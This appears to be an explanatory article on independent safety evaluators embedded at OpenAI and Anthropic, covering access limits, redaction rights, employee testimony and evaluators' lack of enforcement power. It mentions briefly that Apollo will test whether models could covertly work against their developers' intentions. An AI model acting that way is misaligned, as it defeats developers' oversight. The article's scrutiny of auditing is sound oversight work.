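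OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The four will use different approaches, so they are more likely than four similar auditors to think of different conditions to test. For example, Goodfire will analyse the models' internal workings, and Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that they will have less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

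CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the White House accord of late September 2026 only encourages companies to work with an external auditor or evaluator, and that nobody had settled how to fund evaluators or what access to give them.

### What developers want to keep secret

Developers have reasons to limit evaluators' access. Details of their safety work could help people misuse a model, and details of training and computing power are commercially valuable, so an evaluator could take them to a rival. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, the precautions under discussion included having employees observe evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

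The main difficulty is that the same information may be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. One person who knew about past dealings with the companies told Reuters that this leads to arguments and redactions. Training data are a likely example, because seeing them could lead an auditor to test conditions they would never have thought of otherwise. The risk of leaks is a good reason to control what auditors publish and how they handle secrets, but a weaker reason to deny them access, since they can use a secret to choose a test without publishing the secret.

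An audit can also become much less informative if the developer controls what is published. Suppose that an audit would find the fault in an unsafe system 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If readers see every finding, a clean report is 5 times as likely for a safe system as for an unsafe one. If the developer secretly removes half of the bad findings, an unsafe system gets a clean report 60% of the time, and the ratio falls to about 1.7. It returns to 5 if auditors can always disclose that the developer has removed something, because readers can then tell a clean report from an edited one.

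METR holds this right at Anthropic. Anthropic can remove information only in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. According to Reuters' sources, Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking strict control over what evaluators published just days earlier. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

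Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has similar protections. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot ask for a finding to be removed just because it is unfavourable. Apollo will also list the questions it could not assess, which helps readers judge how much the audit might have missed.

The agreement is stricter about what employees say. Apollo can publish information from conversations with them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits the audit's conclusions. OpenAI may want this rule because employees can be mistaken. But employees are valuable to an auditor because they are a source separate from the company's official records, and the rule gives the company some control over that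 source too.

Employees may also be afraid to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. According to CNBC, one wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

### When a finding has no consequences

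Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But those examiners work for a regulator with legal power over the bank, whereas Anthropic invited METR in. If METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to use and Anthropic disagreed, METR could publish its reasons, but it has no announced power to make Anthropic stop using it.

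Publication can still put pressure on a company through its customers, investors and staff. But in Gujarat, the plants facing the harshest penalties cleaned up most. The experiment did not test what honest reports would have achieved without a regulator that could act on them.
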